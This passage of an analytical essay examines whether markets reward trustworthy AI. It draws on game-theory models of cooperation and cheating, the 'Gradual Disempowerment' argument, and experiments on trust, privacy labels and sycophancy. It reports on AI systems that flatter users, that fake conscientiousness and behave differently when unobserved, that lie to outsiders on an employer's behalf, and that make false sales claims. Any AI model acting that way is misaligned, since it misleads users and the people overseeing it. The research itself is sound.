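A cheat also starts from *u′* and gains 1 − *u′* whenever he exploits someone, so his average is

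*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger, which works out as

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′* / (*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second covers what constrained maximisers lose to cheats, and it grows with the number of cheats for each of them. If *u″* is 2/3 and *u′* is 1/3, the condition shortens to

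*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

When constrained maximisers make up half the population, they must be more than 3 times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a cheat they meet. This ratio must exceed 11 when they make up a tenth of the population, and 101 when they make up a hundredth. Even when they make up almost all of it, the ratio must exceed 2.

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. When constrained maximisers make up 10% of the population, they earn 0.30 on average and cheats earn 0.35. At 50%, they earn 0.43 and cheats 0.40, and at 90%, they earn 0.57 and cheats 0.45. Constrained maximisers earn more than cheats only when their share exceeds one third, so constraint shows positive frequency dependence.

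The only losses included in these figures are those from passing up chances to cheat and from being cheated. An AI system with a value overhead also loses something in every interaction, whoever its partner is. If that overhead is 0.05, about a seventh of the gain from cooperating, the share at which constraint becomes the better strategy rises from 33% to 58%.

A rare trait can still spread if those who have it deal with one another often enough. Suppose constrained maximisers are a tenth of the population but half their meetings are with one another. With the same values of *p* and *q*, and no overhead, they earn 0.43 and cheats earn 0.34. A trade association that admits only members with a good record creates this clustering. A few firms could do the same with AI agents by routing work among themselves.

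A constrained maximiser also has to be careful about the terms she accepts. Gauthier distinguishes someone who cooperates only on nearly fair terms from someone who accepts any deal that is better than none. Once others know that a person will accept any such deal, they offer her barely more than she would get without one and take most of the profit from the promises she keeps.

Critics have questioned whether rational agents would adopt the constraint. *Morals by Agreement* treats choosing a disposition as a rational choice, but *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) argues that Gauthier's reasoning can apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are rational too, their dispositions depend on what they expect from everyone else, and nobody can take *r* as given. This is a serious problem for a proof that reason requires morality, but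 it matters less for which traits spread, because a deployed AI system follows the disposition its developer trained into it. But the developers themselves are strategic, and one that expected its rivals to train systems that cheat would have less reason to train a system that cooperates.

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, disagrees with those who say that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma contradicts the logic of game theory because cheating always has a higher payoff. He takes a payoff to be how much a person would value an outcome when deciding alone, and thinks it does not determine by definition what she does in a game.

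Sugden connects constraint with *team reasoning*, in which players ask "What should we do?" and then each do their part. He imagines two footballers who must choose, without talking, to play a pass left or right. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, 11% if both choose right, and none otherwise. Both choosing right is the better plan, but a player who asks only what is best given the other's choice has no reason to choose right until he knows what the other will do. An agent that can reason as a member of a team may therefore be a more valuable partner even where nobody is tempted to cheat.

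### Frank's costly inspection

Gauthier's probabilities stay the same however many cheats there are, but the economist Robert Frank made vigilance depend on its cost. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) uses the example of a blush, which embarrasses a liar but makes a known blusher more trusted. A conscience similarly rules out some profitable acts, but partners who can detect it will offer deals they would refuse to anyone else.

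In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every cheat is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cheats could then deal only with each other and would die out. Real cheats survive because investigating everyone's honesty takes a lot of effort.

A version with round numbers shows where this leads. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat meets an unwary cooperator, the cheat earns 6 and the cooperator nothing. For a fee of 1, a cooperator can inspect potential partners and be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves her 3. If she skips the inspection and cooperators make up a share *h* of the population, she earns 4*h* on average. The two options are equal when

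4*h* = 4 − 1,

or at a share of 75%.

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they inspect potential partners and earn 3, while cheats are left with one another and earn 2, so cooperators multiply. Above 75%, cooperators earn more by not inspecting. At 80%, an unwary cooperator earns 3.20 and a cheat earns 5.20, so cheats multiply until inspection is worthwhile again. Near 75%, honesty therefore becomes less advantageous as it becomes more common (negative frequency dependence), and neither type disappears.

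A lower inspection fee reduces the share of cheats that can survive. At a fee of 0.40 the turning point rises to 90%, and at 1.50 it falls to 62.5%. If the fee exceeds 2, cooperators who inspect earn less than cheats earn from each other, and cooperators cannot survive, whatever their share of the population.

### Why the two models disagree

When cooperators are rare, a cooperator in Frank's model can give up some of her payoff to find another, but one in Gauthier's model meets people at random and so mostly meets cheats. When everyone is honest, Frank's cooperators stop checking for cheats, much as blind adopters do in Bashir and colleagues' model, while Gauthier's agents remain just as good at recognising cheats.

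| Share with the trait | Gauthier's model | Frank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Loses ground unless recognition is very good or its holders cluster | Spreads, because holders pay to find one another |
| Common | Spreads further once past the threshold | Spreads only until inspection stops paying |
| Universal | Lasts if *p*/*q* exceeds 2 | Does not last, because cheats go unnoticed |

The two patterns can occur in a single market. Frank assumes, generously, that a fixed fee buys a good partner however scarce such partners are. If a cooperator instead has to inspect candidates one by one, at 0.10 each, until she finds an honest one, her costs depend on how common honest agents are. When they are half the population, she needs two inspections on average and keeps 3.80. When they are 2% of it, she needs fifty, which cost 5, more than the partnership is worth. The honest share now shrinks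 if it starts below 5%, because cooperators earn less after search costs than the 2 that cheats earn. It grows between 5% and about 97%, and above that nobody bothers to inspect. A newcomer with an unusual trait would therefore face Gauthier's problem, while an industry in which nearly everyone was trustworthy would face Frank's.

Vigilance can also fade even when it carries no disadvantage. Jiborn considers *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In a population where everyone cooperates, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same, so unconditional cooperators may become common by chance. Jiborn's payoffs are 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, and 4 for the cheat and 0 for the other player if only one cheats. With these payoffs and games of ten rounds, a lone cheat does better than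 everyone else once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 63% of the population.

A small, constant share of cheats can prevent this drift, because cheats hurt players who never retaliate more than those who do. If 5% of players always cheat, tit for tat earns an average of 28.95 per game and unconditional cooperation earns 28.50. Jiborn concludes that a community should punish cheats without trying to eliminate every experiment in cheating. He leaves the question of how large the share should be to simulations. Test frauds might keep partners alert while doing less harm than real cheats, as fake phishing emails are supposed to do in offices.

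### Mimics

Both models depend on honest agents having something that cheats find hard to copy, which Frank proposes is emotion. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that if people could easily fake guilt or sympathy, others would stop relying on those emotions, and faking them would no longer be useful. Emotions that people still trust are therefore probably hard to fake.

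Collins is not convinced, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy and faking an emotion seems fairly easy. If cheats are still rare, it may be because their victims tell others, so that a successful fraud ruins the cheat's later opportunities. In that case reputation explains most of what Frank attributes to emotion, and a cheat who can change names or move on escapes the penalty.

In Gauthier's terms, better mimicry raises *q*, and a small rise can eliminate a trait that looked secure. With *p* at 0.8 and the same payoffs as before, constraint wins only if the constrained share of the population is above 14% when *q* is 0.1, 33% when it is 0.2, and 60% when it is 0.3, and it never wins when *q* is 0.4.

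Honest agents may respond by looking more closely at potential partners. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between the ability to read others and the ability to manipulate them. Frank expected investment in scrutiny to grow with the damage cheats do, and by the same logic, investment in manipulation should grow with the gains from cheating. Both sides may end up investing just to keep pace with each other, or one may pull ahead.

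AI can make conscientiousness both easier to fake and easier to check. A developer can train a system to sound conscientious without making it so, and the system won't reveal this by blushing, as a person might. But many users run identical copies of one model, so a single thorough inspection can serve all of them. If an inspection costs 1,000 and ten thousand users split the bill, each pays 0.10. The inspection helps only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is examining it and the developer does not quietly replace it with a new version.

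### Trustworthy to whom

Partners reward an agent for how it treats *them*. Suppose two suppliers secretly agree to keep prices high, so that each gains 3 and their customers lose 10. Each supplier wants a partner who keeps the agreement and the secret, and would consider a partner who reported the scheme to the authorities a cheat. Gauthier's condition for when it is advantageous to be a loyal partner does not include the customers' loss.

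The same holds for AI systems that act on someone's behalf. A company that wants to hide a defect from inspectors would value an agent that is honest with its employer and lies to everyone else, and would turn down one that is honest with everyone. Partner choice can therefore make loyalty common without making honesty common. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues similarly point out that markets have no built-in ethical prohibitions and still support a large trade in human beings.

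Kindness to outsiders can be an advantage if potential partners take it as evidence of how they would be treated. A customer who learns that a supplier cheats the tax office may reasonably expect it to cheat customers as well. Indirect reciprocity works this way, because someone other than the recipient rewards the good deed. But the same evidence can also deter partners. If an AI system reports a client's fraud to protect strangers, honest clients may be reassured, while others conclude that it might report them too.

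Much depends on who labels players as guilty. Jiborn mentions a stricter rule than the one he uses, under which a player also becomes guilty by *helping* someone guilty. Honest traders could use that rule to isolate fraudsters, but a cartel could use it to isolate anyone who dealt with a whistleblower. However the labels work, those with no help to give or withhold, such as future generations or animals, cannot reward or punish anyone, so their interests count only if some of the partners who can choose care about them.

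### When people are no longer the partners who matter

People have influence in these models because others need them. A client's threat to leave worked on a cleaner fish only when the cleaner could not replace that client. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI may make people replaceable in the same sense, throughout the economy and beyond.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy serves people fairly well because people do most of its work and most of its buying. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. People sometimes use this influence deliberately, when they strike, boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues think their unplanned influence is larger. People get most of their money from firms that need their work,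 and having that money to spend gives firms a reason to make what they want.

If AI systems do paid work more cheaply than people, wages stop being people's main source of income. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind those that delegate decisions to AI. AI labour is also easier to scale up, since a firm can copy a system but must train each new employee for years. Schools and workers may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the replacement more likely. An early rise in wages would be consistent with this argument, since in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

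Under the break-even rule, if only human buyers care about a seller's good conduct, their purchases must grow more to cover its cost when they account for a smaller share of sales. For the seller who needed about 11% more customers to recover the cost of a trait, purchases by humans must grow by 16% if humans account for 70% of sales, and by 56% if they account for 20%. The remaining buyers would be AI systems choosing suppliers for firms or for themselves. These systems might well reward sellers for being trustworthy, but towards other AI systems.

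Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

States may not reliably protect people, because they too have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent the public. Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. A belief that AI systems can spread among themselves could survive that ruin. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about it entered the training data of later models, and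 a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in unrelated systems. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small.

People can keep buying without working if they own shares in the companies that use AI or receive a basic income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, which is why they treat relative disempowerment as a separate case. These sources of income would also preserve consumer demand for a time. But a basic income lacks the protection that wages get from an employer's need for the work, so it lasts only as long as those in power choose to pay it.

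Another reply is that AI systems could shop, invest and negotiate for people, and so carry human preferences into markets that people no longer follow. This works only if the agents faithfully follow their owners' preferences and the owners can tell whether they do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for close oversight. An owner who never checks what an agent buys is a blind adopter of that agent.

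*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is far from certain, because mass unemployment could shrink the markets that pay for AI development, or voters could force a halt while governments still depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the political objection, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion. Whether voters or companies would move faster is an empirical question, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes mechanisms for the decline but doesn't estimate its speed.

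## Experiments on whether people choose and pay for trustworthiness

How far demand can support a costly trait depends on how strongly people respond to it, which models can't determine. The easiest way to find out is to ask people, and they usually say they would pay more. In one 2006 survey, over 75% of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound, about 16% of the average price at the time, for fair trade coffee, whose growers receive a guaranteed minimum price. Yet a few years later, fair trade coffee made up little more than 3% of the retail market.

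Economists call a survey answer like this a *stated preference*, as opposed to a *revealed preference*, which is shown by a choice with real consequences for the person making it. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira cite both coffee figures in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* and suspect that some survey respondents gave the answer that made them look good. Part of the gap may also reflect which shops stocked the coffee. Experiments with real purchases can separate these explanations.

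### What an established name is worth

On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay before they see the goods, so they must trust the seller's description. After each sale, the buyer and seller can rate each other. In the site's early years, the auction page showed a seller's score, the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. Comparing sellers with high and low scores would be misleading, because experienced sellers may also write better descriptions and stock better goods.

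Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, was a vintage postcard dealer with an eBay score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his usual name and the other to one of seven new names with no history. He gave every buyer the same service, and listed the two lots in each pair in different weeks so that bidders wouldn't notice the match.

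The established name sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new names, and bidders were willing to pay it 8.1% more. The price estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 20%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since the established name did better in 81 pairs and worse in 58.

Swanson was equally honest under every name, so the 8.1% premium measures what it costs an honest seller to be unknown. It also helps estimate how much cheating a reputation can deter. If buyers always find out about cheating, the premium formula with a discount factor of 0.9 implies that a seller who would lose an 8.1% premium forever has no reason to cheat for a gain of less than 73% of the price. If buyers find out one time in ten, that threshold falls to 7%.

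A smaller experiment tested whether buyers punish sellers for a bad record. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs, with one lot in each pair listed under a name with complaints and the other under a name without. The complaints made no detectable difference to what bidders would pay.

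Bidders had good reason to care about bad ratings. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings disappointed the next buyer 0.7% of the time if they had no neutral or negative ratings, and 2.5% of the time if they had one. But bidders had to click on a seller's score to read the complaints. Resnick and colleagues also cite a study in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. An experiment with 35 pairs could easily miss a small effect, but both results suggest that a public record does little to discipline sellers if buyers have to look for it.

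### A label at the same price and at a higher one

Fair trade, like protection against rare AI disasters, is a credence good, which means buyers can't readily verify it even after purchase. Unlike a postcard buyer, who eventually sees the postcards, a coffee drinker can't tell from the taste how much the grower received and has to rely on a label from an independent certifier.

In 2008 and 2009, Hainmueller and colleagues tested a fair trade label on customers spending their own money in 26 stores of a grocery chain in the north-eastern United States. They used the two best-selling fair trade coffees in the stores' self-service bins. Some stores put the fair trade label on these coffees, and others used a generic label with no ethical message, because any new label might attract attention. At the same price, the fair trade label raised sales by almost 10%.

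Fair trade benefits strangers, whom buyers supposedly have little reason to help. Some shoppers evidently cared about them, though the gain in sales would cover only a small added cost. By the break-even rule, a 10% increase in sales covers a trait that costs up to one eleventh of the seller's margin.

The stores then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, so its buyers would have fully covered an added cost of that size. When the price of the cheaper coffee rose by 9%, its sales fell by 30% as shoppers switched to inexpensive coffees without the label. If the seller had spent the whole increase on the ethical trait, its profit on that coffee would also have fallen by 30%.

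The price test involved only labelled coffee, so it can't separate ethics from taste as reasons for customers' loyalty to the more expensive coffee. But it does show that labelled coffee can keep selling at a higher price to some customers, while the same label fails to protect sales among others. An AI developer whose customers compare prices closely is more likely to resemble the seller of the cheaper coffee.

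The fair trade label wasn't perfectly reliable either. The certifier inspected farms and contracts, but Hainmueller and colleagues describe the existing research on whether certification helped growers as crude, so even specialists had trouble checking the promise that shoppers were rewarding.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants, but the cards let diners see the results when deciding where to eat. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, treated the change as a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but can use for a before-and-after comparison. They found that restaurants' revenue became sensitive to their hygiene, and that inspection scores rose.

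These customers were paying for real meals, and the restaurants responded by improving their measured hygiene. Researchers dispute whether this made diners safer. Jin and Leslie reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the result did not hold when they used better data. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading was introduced, and illness then fell similarly in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A grade records what an inspector found on a particular day, so restaurants can improve their grades without reducing the hazards that make people ill.

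### Choosing between people and bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied the same problem with language models as possible partners. Their three experiments, with 975 participants, used a version of the trust game, in which one player hands over money and hopes to get some back. The standard game has two players. This one was triadic, with a selector and two candidates who competed for the selector's trust. A round went as follows:

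1. The selector received 10 points and could send one question to both candidates.
2. Each candidate wrote a reply, which all three players could read.
3. The selector gave the 10 points to one candidate or kept them. Points given to a candidate tripled to 30.
4. Each candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return if chosen.
5. All three players saw the decisions, including what the rejected candidate would have returned.

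Trusting a candidate was worthwhile only if that candidate returned more than 10 points. In groups made up entirely of people, candidates promised a return in about 60% of their replies but often gave less than they had promised.

Participants played in groups of 15, with five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers explained the rules to the bots but gave them no advice on strategy. Partners changed every round and nobody had a name, so no candidate could build a personal reputation. Participants received a bonus of up to £9 that depended on their points in three randomly chosen rounds.

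The first experiment did not label the bots. They returned 19.1 points on average, while human candidates returned 11.4. A selector who always trusted bots would have nearly doubled the original 10 points. Selectors still chose a bot in 41% of rounds and a human in 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Selectors could have identified the bots by message length. Bot messages averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for human messages, and always choosing the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. Selectors didn't find this rule. They expected about 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, which underestimated the bots by more than 5 points and slightly overestimated the humans. Jiang and colleagues' model of how selectors learned suggests that they attributed humans' stinginess to bots and bots' generosity to humans. Akerlof's car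 buyers similarly judged every seller by the average.

In the second experiment, some groups saw an icon that showed whether each candidate was a person or a bot. At first, this made selectors less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds, they chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, even though they expected bots to return at least as much. In the last five of the ten rounds, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%.

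The icon let selectors learn from experience how each of the two kinds of candidate behaved, but it did not itself indicate generosity. In the first experiment, the bots had been just as generous but gained no advantage from it, because a good trait helps its owner only when others can attribute it to that owner.

People can sometimes work out who deserves the credit without a label. In a third experiment, with 18 rounds, unlabelled bots also overtook people in the second half, by 50% to 41%. But without labels, selectors made larger errors in judging returns, and these errors made them more likely to keep their points rather than trust anyone. Poor labelling can therefore shrink the whole market as well as divide it unfairly.

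The icons were always correct, and candidates could not fake them. After every round, selectors also saw exactly what both candidates had been willing to return, so the detection probability was 1. Buyers of real AI systems lack this certainty, and they rarely learn how a rival system would have handled the same job.

With the icons, participants also credited bots as a group, so a stingy bot would have benefited from the generous bots' reputation, much as the human candidates had before the labels. Jiang and colleagues mention Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires disclosing that AI is involved. That kind of label could help AI systems in general if they behave well, but a developer that spends more than its rivals on honesty needs a label that distinguishes its system from theirs.

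When the human candidates, who had no such label, began to lose business to labelled bots in the second experiment, they returned less instead of competing by returning more. As with Akerlof's sellers, most of the credit for an individual's good conduct would have gone to the group.

### Popular but not better paid

Selectors chose bots more often than people late in the labelled game, but the bots probably still earned less. At the average returns from the first experiment, a bot kept 10.9 of the 30 points when a selector chose it, and a person kept 18.6. Selectors would have had to choose bots 71% more often than people for the two to earn the same. In the second half of the labelled game, they chose bots only 38% more often. This comparison is rough because it combines two experiments, but human candidates returned less in the later rounds of the second one, so the true gap in earnings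 was probably wider.

These bots lost more points by being generous than their generosity earned them, even with a perfect label and full disclosure of results. A bot that returned 14 points instead of 19 might have attracted nearly as many selectors while giving up far fewer points. Jiang and colleagues didn't vary the bots' generosity, so we can't tell from their data how much would have been enough.

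### Judging an agent by how it plays

Selectors can also judge an agent by dealing with it. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used a game called Coins, in which two players, each with their own colour, move around a small room and pick up coins. In the basic version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also deducts 2 points from the other player. The researchers trained some agents to pursue only their own score and others to also give weight to their partner's score. They made half of the agents clumsy by overriding about half of their moves.

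In the third study, each of 301 people played for a minute with one agent and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. Points earned a small cash bonus. The payoffs had changed so that a considerate agent earned points for its partner, which made it worth keeping. Participants also rated the agent's warmth and competence on five-point scales. Each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would play with it again, while competence made no detectable difference. Together, the two ratings predicted the choice better than the participant's score did.

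People found considerate agents much warmer than selfish ones, so they noticed and rewarded a real difference in conduct without any labels. But some of the considerate agents' appeal may have come from being easy to exploit. One participant in the first study admitted taking an agent's coins "because it was easy". Gauthier warned that someone known to accept any deal gets poor terms, and an agent that never retaliates may find many partners who take advantage of it.

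An impression of warmth is also different from the conduct that produced it in Coins. An agent in that game could hardly seem considerate while taking its partner's coins, but a chatbot can seem warm in other ways, including through *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of good advice.

### Bids for a guarantee of privacy

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measured what people would pay for a safer AI system. The 610 participants chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35, which required them to share data about themselves. If the data leaked, a seller's algorithm used it to charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase. A comparison group faced the same possible surcharge through a lottery instead of a data leak.

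Among participants who knew that the chance of the surcharge was 30%, about half chose the AI basket, whether the risk came from a leak or a lottery. Among those who knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% chose it when the risk came from a lottery, 42% when it came from a leak that could expose their preferences, and 34% when the leak could expose their age, gender and income. A developer that gives a credible figure for the risk might therefore win some customers who would stay away if the risk were vague.

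Participants then bid for a label that would rule out a leak, or the lottery, in a second round with a new system. A computer drew a price between 0 and 30 coins, and everyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. This gives people a reason to bid what the label is worth to them, because their bid determines whether they buy it but not the price.

The label could be worth at most 15 coins in money, the difference between the two baskets, because anyone who thought the risk too high could take the standard basket. For a participant who faced a 30% risk and cared only about money, the label was worth 9 coins. Yet people who had used the AI system bid 17.7 on average, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues conclude that users were willing to overpay for certainty, and that such demand could give providers a reason to invest in data security.

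The bids are weaker evidence than they look. Fifty coins were worth a dollar, so the users' average bid was about 35 cents. Bids had to be between 0 and 30 coins, so people bidding at random would have averaged 15 coins, or 30 cents. Bids were similar when the risk came only from a lottery, so participants seem to have been bidding mostly for protection against losing money.

Participants showed clearer signs of concern for privacy when they could revise their bids. Those who had just learned of a leak raised their bids by about 3 coins or slightly more, while those who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs. In the next round, however, people whose data had leaked were more likely than others to choose the AI basket. This may reflect their earlier preference rather than forgiveness, since only people who had already chosen the AI basket could have had a leak.

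Participants did pay for the label, but it was perfectly reliable by design, so Erlei and colleagues call their result an upper bound. They point out that privacy labels in Apple's app store have not always matched what the apps do. If one in three labeled systems leaked as often as unlabeled ones, the label would cut a 30% risk to 10%, and its value to someone who cared only about money would fall from 9 coins to 6. The value could fall further for buyers who want certainty, which an imperfect label can't provide.

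### What people say they want from AI

Stated preferences can match real choices. In the Coins studies, warmth predicted both which agents people said they preferred and which they chose to play with again. But those players gave up nothing by keeping a warm partner. The coffee experiment suggests that stated preferences and choices are more likely to differ when the preferred option costs more, and this may also be true of firms' survey answers about what they look for in AI.

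In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems. The study was a *discrete choice experiment*, which infers how much people value each feature from their choices between bundles of features. Each participant considered a system for medical care, bank loans or education, and made 11 choices between two versions. Each version displayed four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness or avoiding harm.

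Privacy came first overall, followed by fairness and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity (which included support for workers' rights) came last, but the differences were modest. Under the study's statistical model, people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity about 56% of the time.

A minority of participants had much stronger preferences than this average. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups according to their choices. A privacy-centred group, 13% of the total, would choose the private system in the same comparison about 83% of the time. A safety-conscious group of 8% cared most about avoiding harm, and another 32% gave moderate weight to nearly everything. The remaining 47% were "ethically disengaged". Only responsibility, the principle that developers accept legal liability for malfunctions, measurably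 influenced this group, and its effect was small.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the disengaged group may trust institutions to oversee AI, but people who clicked through the questions without thinking would have produced similar results. In either case, a developer that wants to profit from ethical traits can expect much of the demand to come from a small part of the market. A few honest sellers may be enough to serve that part, as with the fifty demanding customers in the earlier example.

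Participants also tended to favour the protection they would need themselves. In medicine they gave more weight to avoiding harm, and for bank loans they ranked fairness first. Sustainability and solidarity ranked low, which suggests that benefits to other people attract less support, even when that support is free.

Participants gave up nothing by supporting a system, because no system cost more or performed worse than another, and no money depended on their answers. They read descriptions of how the developers had designed each system and had no way to test them. Carroll and colleagues note that real customers may wonder whether "privacy focused" is only marketing. They also mention the *privacy paradox*, in which people who say they value privacy keep using services that put it at risk.

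For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Between April and July 2026, each participant considered nine tasks that an AI agent might do for them, such as booking travel or managing a subscription, and wrote down what they would pay. The median was $10 for a single use or $5 a month. The single-use answers ranged from zero, given 29% of the time, to $200,000, which shows that asking about hypothetical payments does little to constrain the answers.

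Participants who trusted an agent more were more likely to offer to pay for it, but those who made an offer did not offer more if they trusted it more. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of offering to pay for a single use by 1.45. That would raise the share of people willing to pay from the average of 71% to about 78%. The size of the offer depended more on how much money people expected the agent to save them.

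If the pattern held in a real market, trustworthiness would bring a developer more customers without letting it charge each of them more. The growth in this example is about 10%, similar to the growth from the fair trade label. But the survey can't show that making an agent more trustworthy would cause that growth, because people who already like a particular use of AI may both trust the agent more and be more willing to pay for it. Nobody in the study paid for an agent, and Wheeler and colleagues did not offer a choice between a cheaper agent and a more trustworthy one.

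## Experiments in which approval rewards the wrong trait

A chatbot can seem fair by agreeing with someone, or knowledgeable by sounding sure, and so win customers from more honest rivals. Developers also train their models on people's approval, so when people approve of the wrong trait, they affect how future systems behave as well as which current ones sell.

### Agreement that passes for good judgement

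In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that each writer was at fault, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

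The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments on how people respond, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one such post and read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares the flattering version with the critical one.

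| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants rated the flattering chatbot higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, which are the responses an honest developer hopes to get through honesty. They described it with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical chatbot. The flattery also harmed people outside the conversation, who became less likely to receive an apology.

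The second experiment probably overstates the penalty for honesty. Its critical chatbot was instructed to find fault, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have rated it lower for being unfair. The first experiment avoids this problem because its critical answers followed the forum's verdict, yet the gain in rated quality was the same.

The first experiment also varied the tone, so that some answers sounded like a machine and others like a close friend. In the machine-like tone, flattery raised the stated likelihood of returning by an estimated 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the friendly tone, the gain was only about 0.3 points, and the gain in moral trust disappeared. These differences were barely statistically significant, but they suggest that an honest system could win back much of its lost approval with a friendly tone, at very little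 cost to the developer.

People also reward flattery when they can compare systems side by side, though they reward other things more. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model at once without knowing which was which. Two versions were trained further on ratings that people had given chatbots two years earlier, one using everyone's pooled ratings and the other also adapting to each participant's own.

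Participants preferred both of these models to the ordinary version. Asked the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10, they said $0.33 more for the model trained on pooled ratings and $0.43 more for the personalised one than for the ordinary version. These amounts were hypothetical, unlike the bids for Erlei and colleagues' privacy label.

Kirk and colleagues used another language model to score the conversations for several traits. On ten-point scales, the two specially trained models were about half a point more sycophantic than the others and about half a point more specific, meaning that they gave concrete answers instead of platitudes. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.2 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. By this calculation, sycophancy accounts for about 1 point of the trained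 models' 7-point lead and specificity for about 2. This division is rough because the researchers did not vary the traits independently, but it suggests that training on approval improved the models in one respect and made them worse in another. A developer who looked only at the ratings could not distinguish these effects.

### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used approval to make models more competitive and then checked what else had changed. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

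For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people with different life stories, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on whichever version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new items, using GPT-4o to look for false claims and other harmful content. The models had instructions to remain truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone although the product description did not mention silicone.

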